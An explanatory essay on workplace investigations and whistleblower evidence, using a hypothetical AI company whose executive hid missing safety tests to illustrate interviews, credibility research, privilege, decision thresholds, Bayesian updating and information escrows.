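Investigators also have to distinguish first-hand accounts from second-hand ones. If a colleague reports that the vice president mentioned six unfinished tests on March 11, that is first-hand evidence of what the vice president said and second-hand evidence about the tests. It is much better evidence of the vice president's knowledge than of Fenwick's work. An engineer who only heard about the conversation can do little more than direct the investigator to the colleague. Company investigators don't have to follow the courts' rules on hearsay, but they should trace a second-hand account to its source before relying on it.

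### Interviews

Investigators commonly interview the reporter first, then the witnesses, and the subject last, when they know enough to ask precise questions. They may then re-interview people whose accounts the subject disputed. ISO's guidance doesn't prescribe an order, but it recommends a schedule that prevents interviewees from tampering with the questions and answers. According to training slides hosted by San José State University, what witnesses hear or read about a case may affect their memories, and witnesses can become invested in the outcome.

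The Association prefers open-ended questions. SHRM suggests asking employees to write down what happened, since their written account may be inconsistent with what they said in the interview. It also warns that harsh interrogation can lead to claims of coerced false confessions.

Interviewers can learn more by waiting to reveal their evidence. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, had 82 police trainees question mock suspects, some of whom were lying. Half of the trainees had learned to use the evidence strategically, for example by asking about the events before disclosing it. Those trainees judged 85 percent of the suspects correctly, compared with 56 percent for the others, because liars who didn't know the evidence tended to contradict it. An executive with a lawyer may be harder to catch out than a volunteer in an experiment.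 Still, Larkfield's investigator should ask what the vice president knew about the testing before producing the message, and then let the vice president explain it.

Interviewers often ask people to keep the investigation confidential. ISO's guidance recommends also emailing a notice to the person who made the report, with warnings about penalties that can include dismissal or criminal liability. Following this advice literally is risky for an American company. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid the SEC $130,000 over a confidentiality statement it had made witnesses sign in internal investigations. The statement threatened them with discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody the statement had silenced, but objected that it could silence people. A safer notice tells witnesses that they remain free to contact the authorities.

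### Deciding whom to believe

In 1999 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) published harassment guidance that listed five factors for choosing between conflicting accounts: plausibility, motive to falsify, corroboration, past record and demeanor. The EEOC cautioned that no single factor was decisive. These factors have become standard in workplace investigations.

An account is plausible if it makes sense on its face. Busy executives leave attachments unopened, so it is plausible that the vice president missed the invoice. This becomes less plausible once the colleague describes their conversation about it. Investigators can easily misjudge plausibility in a field they don't know, which is one reason to follow Debevoise's advice and include someone with AI expertise.

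Almost everyone in a dispute has some motive to lie. The vice president's bonus may depend on the launch, and the contract manager may resent a missed promotion. The manager's resentment hardly matters to the claim about the invoice, because the invoice itself lists four tests. It would matter more if the company had only his word.

Corroboration usually deserves the most weight, and at Larkfield the calendar corroborates the colleague's account. A past record is weaker evidence. If an earlier investigation had found that the vice president misled the board about testing, that finding would make the new allegation more believable but wouldn't prove it. The EEOC has made the same point about past harassment.

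How a witness looks and sounds is a poor guide to whether they are lying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or aids. The participants were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognized 47 percent of the lies and mistook 39 percent of the true statements for lies. At those rates, if half of an investigator's witnesses are lying, only about 55 percent of those who seem to be lying actually are.

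The main problem is that liars don't behave very differently from anyone else. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that many had little or no connection with it. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) concluded that people mostly rely on reasonable cues, but that the cues are too weak to help much. Bond and DePaulo also found that people seem more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. This puts a contract manager who fears for his job at a disadvantage against an executive who presents to the board every quarter.

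Most of this research used low-stakes lies. When Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) showed police officers videos of real suspects, the officers did better, but they were right only about 65 percent of the time. The Association recommends in-person interviews partly because they help investigators assess credibility. Meeting in person may build trust and make it easier to go through documents together, but the research gives investigators little reason to rely on their impressions of a witness's manner. If a witness seems evasive, the investigator should record which question the witness failed to answer.

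### The finding, the report and the reporter

The investigator should make a separate finding on each allegation. Larkfield's investigator might find that the board heard a false statement but be unable to determine whether the vice president knew it was false. ISO's guidance allows a finding of "substantiated", "unsubstantiated" or "inconclusive". The "inconclusive" option is useful because people often take "unsubstantiated" to mean that the subject is innocent.

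Under ISO's guidance, an investigation can end when the team can explain the incident coherently or has run out of sources. A coherent explanation may still be wrong. For example, the theory that the vice president never opened the invoice was plausible, but the messages contradicted it. Before closing a case, investigators should look for the records most likely to disprove the explanation they favor.

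The Association recommends a written report only if the employer asks for one, while ISO's guidance recommends putting the results in writing in every case. *Eight keys to an effective workplace investigation*, a guide from the law firm Constangy, recommends recording the scope, the interviews, the documents, any credibility assessments, and the reasons for significant decisions. The Association also suggests that investigators note any evidence the employer refused to produce. If the report is oral, directors who later doubt the finding have very little to check.

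The reporter should hear back too. Safecall's *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards*, a summary of ISO's whistleblowing guideline, includes feedback to the reporter as part of closing a case. ISO's investigation guidance is weaker, since it leaves it to the investigation team to propose whether to tell the reporter the result. Larkfield may have to keep any discipline private, but it can usually tell the contract manager which questions it examined and what it concluded. Talking to him before closing the case would be even better. For example, if the investigator has found no other invoices from Fenwick, the manager might remember that Fenwick sometimes bills through a subsidiary.

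### When the subject controls the investigators

Suppose the vice president's message went to Larkfield's chief executive, who replied, "Agreed." The compliance officer, the general counsel and the IT staff who manage the mailboxes all work for the chief executive, who is now a subject of the complaint.

The board can give the inquiry to its audit committee or to a special committee, a group of directors appointed for this one matter. The members should have had no part in the events and have no close ties to the chief executive. They should hire their own lawyers, preferably from a firm that doesn't normally advise the company, and their own forensic specialists. The instruction in ISO's guidance that investigators should do nothing "detrimental to the objectives of the management" is particularly unsuitable here.

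Outside lawyers are more independent than employees, but they normally act as advocates for their clients. *Attorneys Conducting Impartial Workplace Investigations* describes agreements that hire a lawyer as an impartial investigator and expressly rule out advocacy. The lawyer may still hope for more work from the client. Oppenheimer Investigations Group, a firm that conducts such inquiries, cites investigations that upheld complaints despite bad results for the employer. These examples show that paid investigators can reach unwelcome findings, but not how often they do. The firm also argues that investigators have reason to be impartial because they care about their reputations and may face scrutiny later.

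Whoever sets an investigation's scope has great influence over its result. If Larkfield asks only whether the chief executive broke the law, the answer may well be no, even if the chief executive deceived the board. If it asks whether the vice president lied, the investigators may never examine the chief executive's role. A better question is whether management has given the board accurate information about safety testing since January. The committee should put that question in writing and let the investigators widen it if necessary. Narrow scope damaged the inquiries at Enron in 2001 and McDonald's in 2019.

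### Should the findings stay private?

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees' communications with company lawyers during an internal investigation. A federal appeals court held in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014) that getting legal advice need only be one of the investigation's significant purposes. Debevoise recommends considering outside counsel, partly because using them may strengthen a claim of privilege.

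The privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts. In a lawsuit, Larkfield might have to produce the invoice, and the vice president might have to testify about it, while the lawyers' interview notes would usually stay secret.

The privilege belongs to the company, so the company can waive it and disclose what a witness said, even if the witness objects. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the Supreme Court said that a company's officers and directors normally make that decision. If the chief executive is under investigation, the committee's agreement with its lawyers should therefore require them to report only to the committee and let the committee decide who else sees the findings.

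Supporters of privileged, unpublished reports argue that witnesses will speak more openly and that lawyers can be blunt about the company's mistakes. Privacy also protects people who were wrongly accused. Directors who expect a report to guide lawsuits against the company may decide not to commission one, or may ask for it orally.

Critics respond that secrecy lets the company publish a favorable conclusion while hiding a narrow scope or missing evidence. The person who raised the concern also can't correct mistakes in the report if they never see it. An article in the National Law Review argues that the Justice Department's model of internal reporting and investigation gives companies more opportunities for a cover-up. OpenAI published only a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's 2024 inquiry.

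A well-advised witness knows that the company can hand their statement to prosecutors, which weakens the argument about openness. The concerns about privacy and lawsuits are more serious, but they don't justify withholding everything. A company can keep its lawyers' advice separate and publish the investigation's scope, the kinds of records examined, any limits on access, and a finding on each allegation. This still carries some legal risk, because a court may decide that partial disclosure waived privilege over related material.

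Investigators should share safety information with the people who need it without waiting for the investigation to end. Larkfield's engineers need to know that six misuse tests are missing, even if no one outside the committee ever learns what the chief executive knew. The committee can tell them immediately without releasing any interview notes, and Fenwick can run the tests while the investigation continues.

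## Arguments and models for setting the threshold

Larkfield's committee can order the six missing tests based on one invoice, but it would need far more evidence to dismiss the vice president. Professional guidance assumes this difference but seldom specifies how large it should be. Philosophers have asked when an employee may or must go public, and economists have studied how much weight an accusation deserves when nobody can check it.

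### The duty to speak up

Much of the ethical debate starts from the business ethicist Richard De George, whose conditions The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* presents as the standard framework. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, part of a course for engineers, lists five:

1. The organization's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
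2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. She has used up the other internal procedures, or as many as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.
4. She has, or can get, evidence that "would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that she is right about the threat.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

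For De George, the first three conditions make going public permissible, and the last two make it a duty. An employee with thin evidence may therefore speak out, but she does nothing wrong by staying quiet. Larkfield's contract manager has no duty to call a newspaper, because his invoice might convince an outsider that tests are missing but falls far short of showing that the model will hurt anyone.

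The philosopher Michael Davis thinks this theory fits real whistleblowers badly. It treats the duty as modest, like a passer-by's duty to help when helping requires little sacrifice, yet whistleblowers often lose their careers. It requires serious harm to the public, although many whistleblowers reveal frauds or lies that injure nobody. It also requires a good chance of success, which they seldom have. Davis tests the theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified about the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The seven astronauts were already dead, so his testimony couldn't save them.

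Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes Davis's argument that the duty derives from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On this view, the contract manager has a stronger duty than a salesperson who hears the same story, because the vice president's false statement relies on a contract that the manager runs.

Defenders of De George reply that Davis misreads the theory and the cases. They say De George described conditions that are enough to create a duty, and that other reasons might create one too. This accounts for the frauds that injure nobody, but it doesn't explain why anyone should have to give up a career. Davis's complicity theory also has a gap, because it gives no duty to an engineer who stumbles on a lethal defect in a product she never worked on, and she surely ought to tell someone.

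The two theories also differ in the evidence they require. Davis requires the employee's belief to be justified and true, but the employee doesn't need proof that would persuade a stranger. An engineer who has watched a system misbehave for years may have an excellent reason to worry but no document that proves it.

Both theories mainly address going public. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes reports inside an organization from reports to the authorities and to the public, and describes public reports as the most ethically difficult. Under De George's second condition, the employee tells her superior, and only the fourth condition requires convincing evidence. A manager who tells Larkfield's tester to come back when she can convince an outsider is applying the fourth condition to a report that falls under the second. Her report only has to justify the next step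 inside the company, and how much evidence that takes depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### The cost of each mistake

Someone deciding whether to act on a concern can make two mistakes. They can act when the concern is unfounded, at a cost of C. Or they can fail to act when it is correct, and suffer a loss of L that acting would have averted. Let p be the probability that the concern is correct. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × L. Acting is better when

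p × L > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule. Only the ratio of C to L matters.

| Decision | C | L | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Delay a launch | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Dismiss someone | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Suppose Larkfield's only options are to launch its model or delay it. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, launching has an expected loss of 8 and delaying has an expected loss of 18, so Larkfield should launch. At 30 percent, the expected losses are 24 and 14, so it should delay.

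The last row is the preponderance standard, which makes sense if dismissing an innocent executive is as bad as keeping a guilty one. Someone who thinks the wrongful dismissal is three times as bad should require 75 percent confidence in guilt. This is the basic argument for requiring clear and convincing evidence before imposing a severe penalty.

The formula also shows why the 50 percent standard suits a launch badly, since that standard treats a needless delay as equal in harm to an accident. A one-in-twenty chance of disaster justifies a delay if the disaster would be more than 19 times as bad as a needless delay, which it easily might be for a product that could kill people. The managers who wanted engineers to prove that Challenger was unsafe to launch had set the threshold even higher than 50 percent.

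The threshold this formula gives is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. If one director puts the loss from a dangerous launch at 80 and another puts it at 1,980, their thresholds are 20 percent and 1 percent. They could agree about every piece of evidence and still vote differently. They would do better to argue about the size of the loss than about whether there is "enough evidence".

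The threshold also depends on whose losses the company counts. Customers might bear three-quarters of the harm from a faulty model, while the company bears the whole cost of a delay. If Larkfield counts only its own share of the harm, 20 out of 80, its threshold for delaying the launch rises from 20 to 50 percent, even if everyone reads the evidence correctly and acts in good faith.

Anyone can push the threshold close to zero by claiming a very large L, such as a million deaths caused by a model, and a company that accepted every such claim would never launch anything. L includes only the loss that acting would avert, which partly solves this problem. If a delay gives Larkfield only an even chance of finding and fixing the fault, L falls from 80 to 40 and the threshold rises to 33 percent. Limiting L this way helps with ordinary hazards but not much when the possible loss is enormous. In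 that case, the sensible course is usually to look for a cheap test.

### Cheap steps before expensive ones

Reversible steps need less proof because a mistake costs less, and some of them also produce information. By the table's numbers, Larkfield shouldn't delay the launch at a 10 percent chance of danger, and launching has an expected cost of 8. If a two-day test costs 1 and would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, running it and launching only a safe model has an expected cost of 1. If the test missed a quarter of dangerous models, the expected cost would still be only 3 (1 for the test and 2 for the dangerous models it missed). The tester's evidence can therefore be too weak to justify a long delay but strong enough to justify the test.

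A hold also gets more expensive the longer it lasts. Two days may cost Larkfield almost nothing, while two months could lose it a major customer. An interim measure should have an end date, and extending it should require more evidence than starting it did.

Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. Larkfield can reinstate a suspended vice president, but colleagues will remember the suspension. The launch may be the hardest step to reverse. If Larkfield publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

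### What a second report adds

To use the threshold, someone must estimate p, which requires knowing how much each new report should change the estimate. Suppose the claim is that the vice president routinely hides missing tests from the board. Before anyone reports it, the compliance officer thinks the chance is 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. The officer also thinks that a colleague in a position to know would report it 20 percent of the time if it were true, and 5 percent of the time if it were false, through malice or misunderstanding. By these estimates, a report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

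Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence, multiplies the odds by four for each independent report:

- One report makes the odds 4 to 19, or about 17 percent.
- Two reports make them 16 to 19, or about 46 percent.
- Three reports make them 64 to 19, or about 77 percent.

Under the illustrative thresholds, one report easily justifies an inquiry, two would justify delaying the launch, and three would justify a dismissal. In practice, the inquiry should produce better evidence than a third report would.

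This arithmetic depends on the reports being independent. If the second colleague heard the story from the first and would repeat it whether or not it was true, the second report multiplies the odds by one and the probability stays at 17 percent. If the second colleague had also seen something suspicious, the report might be twice as likely under a true claim as under a false one, which would raise the probability to about 30 percent. So the officer has to ask each person where their information came from before counting the reports.

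The calculation also leaves out the people who said nothing. Suppose ten colleagues were in a position to know and only one reported. At the officer's rates, there would be an average of two reports if the claim were true and 0.5 if it were false. One report and nine silences would therefore slightly lower the probability that the claim is true, to about 4 percent. Silence is much weaker evidence against a claim when staff are afraid to report. If fear of the vice president made everyone only a quarter as likely to report, the same lone report would raise the probability to about 13 percent.

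All these inputs are guesses. If the officer had started at 1 percent instead of 5, three independent reports would raise the probability to only 39 percent. The method is good for checking whether a new report adds anything, but much worse for producing a figure to put in a case file.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) compares the reluctance to make the first accusation to what economists call the "penguin problem", in which hungry penguins gather at the edge of the ice but none wants to enter the water first in case there is a killer whale. A lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish than a group. She may also be unsure that what she saw was wrong until she hears that it bothered somebody else.

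Anti-retaliation laws don't remove the problem, because a company can punish people in ways that are hard to prove. The Los Angeles Police Department, for example, used to punish officers who reported misconduct by transferring them to stations far from their homes, a practice known as "freeway therapy".

Reporting is dangerous partly because the company's response can reveal who spoke. Chassang and Padró I Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model a game between a principal, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. At Larkfield these would be the board, the vice president and the contract manager. The vice president can threaten to retaliate against the contract manager if the board intervenes. If the board intervenes only after a report, intervening reveals that the contract manager talked, so the threat keeps him quiet.

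Their solution is to make an investigation reveal less about whether someone reported. The board should sometimes investigate without a report and sometimes not investigate after one. Suppose the vice president thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the contract manager has reported. If Larkfield investigates only after reports, an investigation makes the vice president certain that he has. If it investigates 60 percent of the time after a report and 30 percent of the time without one, an investigation raises the vice president's estimate only to one in three. Retaliating after an investigation would then often punish the manager when he had said nothing. Staying silent would no longer keep him safe, so the threat would lose much of its force.

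This works only if the board commits to its policy and the vice president learns nothing from the investigation except that it is happening. On a small team, the investigator's questions may reveal the source. A more serious problem for safety is that a company can't responsibly ignore 40 percent of the warnings it gets before a launch. Larkfield would do better to routinely compare every testing invoice with its plan. The check would cost more, but the contract manager's report wouldn't have to trigger anything that the vice president could see.

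### Information escrows

Ayres and Unkovic propose a different kind of protection, in which an independent agent holds an allegation in confidence and forwards it only after receiving a set number against the same person. Someone who files an allegation doesn't know whether it is the first, but she knows she won't be the only accuser if it is forwarded. Later accusers can't copy an allegation they have never seen, and each allegation is recorded and dated when the events are more recent.

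Ayres and Unkovic simulated an escrow for complaints against professors who had harassed between one and four students. They assumed that without the escrow, 10 percent of victims would complain directly. With it, they assumed that 5 percent of those victims would use the escrow instead, as would 15 percent of those who would otherwise have stayed silent. Two deposits triggered a complaint. The escrow raised a harasser's average chance of facing an investigation from 27.3 to 31.2 percent.

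About three-quarters of the deposits were never matched. When the simulation required three allegations instead of two, 97 percent went unmatched. When it assumed that 70 percent of victims would complain directly, the escrow slightly reduced the number of investigations, because it diverted people who would have spoken anyway. Ayres and Unkovic got their assumptions by informally asking professors and students, and their model left out false accusations. The model supports trying an escrow where most people keep quiet, but only a field test could show how much one would help a real company.

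A person who wrongs only one employee is slightly safer with an escrow than without one, because the only accuser may deposit a complaint that is never matched. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors complain directly at any time. They also worry that investigators might come to treat every lone complaint as weak.

False accusers could misuse the system too. Someone might deposit an invented complaint to find out whether anyone else had made one, and two people with a grudge could agree on a story. Ayres and Unkovic suggest looking for signs that the accusers couldn't have colluded, such as having attended the school at different times. That won't work when the accusers are on the same small team and see each other every day. The accused may also struggle to find an alibi for something that supposedly happened years ago, while the accuser has an account recorded at the time. Ayres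 and Unkovic would let people who fear an accusation deposit their own version of events, but an innocent person may not expect to be accused.

Ayres and Unkovic also suggest escrows for whistleblowers, but escrows would suit conduct concerns much better than risk concerns. An escrow matches allegations by the name of the accused, and Larkfield's tester isn't accusing anyone, so the agent would have to recognize that two differently worded reports described the same fault in the same model. Her warning could also sit in escrow while Larkfield launched the product. If only one colleague has seen the same results, and he has a 15 percent chance of making a deposit, there is an 85 percent chance that the agent never releases her warning. The agent could release unmatched warnings shortly before launch, but then the tester would lose the safety in numbers that an escrow is meant to provide.

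### How far to trust several accusers

*Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) examines why two accusers should be believed when neither has any documents. In its model of sexual misconduct, honest accusers and liars have the same things to gain and lose. The only difference is that a real victim has more reason to expect another victim than a liar has to expect another liar, because guilty people tend to offend again.

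This makes real victims more willing to go first, because their report may encourage someone else to support it. Liars are more likely to wait until another accusation makes theirs believable. Prompt reports therefore deserve more weight than ones that arrive after somebody else has spoken, although honest people also wait when reporting would seriously harm them. In the Bayesian example, a colleague's accusation against the vice president might deserve a multiplier of two instead of four if it came only after the first complaint became public, even without copying.

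Lee and Suen also conclude that two reports from an escrow are less credible than two open ones. They studied a system like Callisto, an online escrow that eight universities had adopted by 2017. "Once you seal an allegation, you kill the encouragement effect," Lee told the American Economic Association. In the model, that effect makes honest accusers behave differently from liars. Forcing every report through an escrow could even make victims less willing to come forward, depending on how much credibility the authorities require before they act.

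Ayres and Unkovic expect sealed reports to be more credible, since nobody can copy them. The disagreement is partly about whether liars more often imitate an accusation they have heard or are already prepared to lie and waiting for another accuser. A company that doesn't know which is more common should at least keep the escrow optional.

Lee and Suen's reasoning depends on offenders acting out of habit. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, assume that offenders plan, and reach nearly the opposite result. If the punishment is severe and requires several complaints, an offender has a reason to limit the number of victims. A victim then expects to be the only one, while someone who wasn't wronged but has a grudge thinks it more likely that other victims exist. People then base their decision to report on what they expect others to do, and in the extreme case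 their reports are almost worthless as evidence.

A company may do better to judge each accusation separately. Suppose three employees accuse the vice president of three different lies, and each accusation is 40 percent likely to be true. If the accusations are independent, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one is true. With a 50 percent threshold for dismissal, a company that pools the accusations would dismiss the vice president, while one that judges them separately would not. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) find that when punishment is severe, pooling leads to uninformative reports and frequent offenses, even though it appears to make better use of the evidence. Judging each accusation separately makes reports informative and offenses rare. If a company pools accusations, a lighter punishment can reduce these problems.

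This supports the investigators' practice of making a separate finding on each allegation. It is less persuasive as advice to a board deciding whether to keep trusting its chief executive. A 78 percent chance that the chief executive has lied at least once is a good reason to lose confidence, even if the directors can't say which statement was the lie. They could reasonably consider accusations together when deciding whether to investigate or trust someone, and separately when deciding what that person did.

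An investigator rarely knows whether a subject acts from habit or calculation, so it is hard to know which model applies. Both models also assume that there is no hard evidence, but in a technology company there often is. A message like the vice president's "leave it off the slides" might be 100 times more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Finding it would then raise the compliance officer's estimate from 5 percent to 84 percent, which is higher than three independent accusers could raise it.

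## What experiments and hotline records show

The compliance officer in the last example guessed that a colleague would report a true claim 20 percent of the time and a false one 5 percent of the time. Companies usually can't check guesses like these because they rarely learn for certain which reports were true. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can see what everyone did, so they know which reports were false.

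### False reports in the laboratory

Laws that protect anyone with a reasonable belief might encourage weak employees to make false reports to keep their jobs. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018; published in the *European Economic Review* in 2020) tested this with 600 participants, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg.

Participants played 30 rounds in changing groups of four. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who could only lose money. A round went like this:

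1. The employer decided whether to break a fictitious law, which earned the employer 50 points and harmed the third party.
2. The employee decided whether to ask the prosecutor to investigate. Employees chose in advance what they would do if the employer was guilty and if the employer was innocent.
3. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived, and decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points.
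4. The employer could dismiss the employee, unless the employee was protected.

In each round, the computer made half of the employees, on average, so unproductive that their employers would gain by replacing them. These employees had a reason to accuse an innocent employer whenever a report would protect their jobs.

The researchers compared three versions of a game, one with no protection, one that protected everyone who reported, and one that protected employees only if an investigation confirmed misconduct. An earlier draft, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), called protection that was easy to get "belief-based" and the stricter kind "fact-based".

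| | No protection | Any report protected | Only confirmed reports protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employees reporting a guilty employer | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Productive employees reporting a guilty employer | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees reporting an innocent employer | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Productive employees reporting an innocent employer | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

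As its supporters hope, belief-based protection led employees to report much more of the real misconduct. But it also led to many false reports, and prosecutors investigated fewer of the reports they received. Employers misbehaved about as often as without protection. Those with productive employees broke the law 56 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent without protection, but the difference was not statistically significant.

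The threshold formula in the last section explains the prosecutors' caution. They lost 20 points for a needless investigation and 10 for ignoring real misconduct, so investigating paid only if the chance of misconduct was above 20 / (20 + 10), or 67 percent. The share of reports that were true was 71 percent without protection but 58 percent with belief-based protection, so a prosecutor who cared only about money should have ignored reports made under that protection. Many investigated anyway, especially those who gave more to a stranger in a separate game at the end of the session.

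This makes the result less worrying for safety reports than it first seems. If Larkfield opens an inquiry whenever the chance of a serious problem is above 1 percent, it should look into a report whether 71 or 58 percent of such reports are true. False reports would still take up investigators' time, but they wouldn't be a reason to stop investigating.

True and false reports also looked exactly alike in the game, and the prosecutor couldn't ask which invoice the employee had seen or check it against a plan. A company can do both, and an employee who invents a complaint to avoid being fired will find it harder to supply matching records. The experiment therefore supports asking reporters for checkable details, but it gives little support for requiring them to prove their case.

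Some of the false reports look like self-protection rather than malice. In the belief-based game, 44 participants had at least one turn as a productive employee with an innocent employer. Ten of them always made a false report in that position and 16 never did. The ten were more averse to risk and may have been trying to protect themselves against dismissal, even though employers almost never dismissed productive employees who kept quiet. Without protection, employers dismissed 30 percent of the productive employees who did report, although an employer lost 10 points for each dismissal.

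Mechtenberg and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of false reports when they tightened the rule slightly to protect only employees whose reports led to an investigation. Deducting 10 points from the employer for each investigation, to make false reports more harmful, didn't discourage them either.

Fact-based protection produced many true reports and few false ones in the game because investigations there were instant and infallible. When the researchers made investigations miss 30 percent of real misconduct, employers with unproductive employees misbehaved 32 percent of the time, up from 20, and employers with productive employees did so 65 percent of the time, up from 46. Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend the rule for real workplaces, where a whistleblower might wait years for a court to confirm the misconduct. The rule would suit Larkfield's tester particularly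 badly, because nobody can confirm before the launch that the model will hurt someone.

### Reports without a name

American listed companies must accept anonymous complaints about accounting, but the people who receive these complaints may not believe them. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) reported that 83 audit committee members found anonymous allegations less credible and devoted fewer resources to them, but the experiment turned out to be unusable.

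The journal retracted the article in 2015. According to the notice quoted in Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), James Hunton had generated the data and, when asked, provided nothing to support their validity. His former university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. His co-author, Jacob Rose, had requested the retraction. The study is no longer evidence that audit committees distrust anonymous reports, though they may well do so.

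The evidence is better for chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments and often handle complaints. In *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012) gave 79 chief audit executives and deputies an allegation of false financial reporting. They varied whether the source was anonymous and whether the wrongdoers had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, which would reflect badly on the audit department, or had found a way around the controls.

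The auditors found anonymous reports significantly less credible. They were also more skeptical of allegations that reflected badly on their own departments, but assigned more resources to investigating them.

Guthrie's dissertation (2008), *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, described an experiment of the same design with 94 chief auditors and deputies, who averaged 13 years of audit experience. They too found anonymous reports less credible, but they didn't assign significantly fewer resources to them. Their comments suggest that they deliberately set their doubts aside and meant to investigate fully. Allegations embarrassing to the department got no more resources than the others, so that part of the 2012 result is less certain. The dissertation also concluded that audit committees might be less diligent than auditors, but based this on what appears to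 be an earlier version of the retracted study.

These auditors behaved sensibly, because an anonymous report can be half as believable as a signed one and still be well above the threshold for opening an inquiry. Companies get into trouble when they decide whether to look for evidence based on how credible a report seems, since they need that evidence to judge whether the report was right.

Many people withhold their names when they can. Guthrie cites an industry benchmark for 2003 to 2006 in which 54 percent of all hotline reports were anonymous, compared with only 36 percent of reports about fraud or corruption. These figures are twenty years old, and they don't explain the gap. People who report fraud may be more confident of their evidence, or they may be auditors and accountants whose job is to report it.

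Neither auditor experiment tested whether a good document makes up for a missing name. It probably does when the claim depends on the document, as with the contract manager's invoice. His name would matter more if he were describing a private conversation, because the investigator would need to ask him what each person said and who else was in the room.

### When several people have the same evidence

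Employees with strong evidence of fraud may be less likely to report it if they know that others have seen the evidence too. *Reporting Fraud* (Brink, Eller and Gan, 2015) studied this bystander effect and found it when the evidence was strong, but not when it was weak. People who knew that others were aware felt less personal responsibility to report.

At Larkfield, an invoice that plainly shows six missing tests could therefore go unreported because the whole finance team has seen it, and each person might reasonably assume that somebody else has already called the compliance office. In the last section's calculation, one report and nine silences slightly lowered the probability that the vice president had hidden missing tests. Those silences are much weaker evidence if the invoice was obvious and everyone knew that everyone had seen it. An investigator should ask the quiet colleagues what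 they saw, and not infer from their silence that they saw nothing.

The strength of the evidence may also affect where people take a concern. Participants in an experiment generally said they were more likely to report a fraud inside the company than to the SEC. Offering a reward for internal reports made those with weak evidence less inclined to go to the SEC. But people with strong evidence whose employer offered the reward were the most inclined to go there. A company that pays for internal reports can't assume it will be the first, or the only one, to hear the best-supported concerns.

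Participants in experiments like these only say what they would do, and they risk nothing, so they probably overstate their willingness. This makes the comparisons between conditions more useful than the overall level of willingness.

### Two million hotline reports

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of hotline systems. About 55 percent of the reports concerned personnel matters, such as harassment and discrimination. Business integrity, which includes bribery and falsified records, made up 15.7 percent, misuse of company assets 11.8 percent, and workplace safety 8.1 percent. Accounting, the subject for which the law requires these channels, made up 0.7 percent.

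Accounting complaints are rare, but employees are still important in uncovering fraud. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite research by Dyck, Morse and Zingales on 216 cases of fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 percent of the cases to light, more than the SEC or the auditors did.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them. A busy hotline is therefore not necessarily a sign of trouble, though executives may take it as one. According to an article about an earlier version of the study, published by NAVEX Global (2018), a one standard deviation increase in hotline use, which is a large but not extraordinary difference between companies, was associated with 6.9 percent fewer lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlements over three years.

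Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a large number of reports reflects management's effort to address problems early. This is plausible, because a company that hears about a dangerous machine from an employee can repair it before someone is injured and sues. Some executives told the researchers that they aimed to have no reports at all. A company can easily achieve that by not telling employees that the hotline exists, as noted in the NAVEX Global article.

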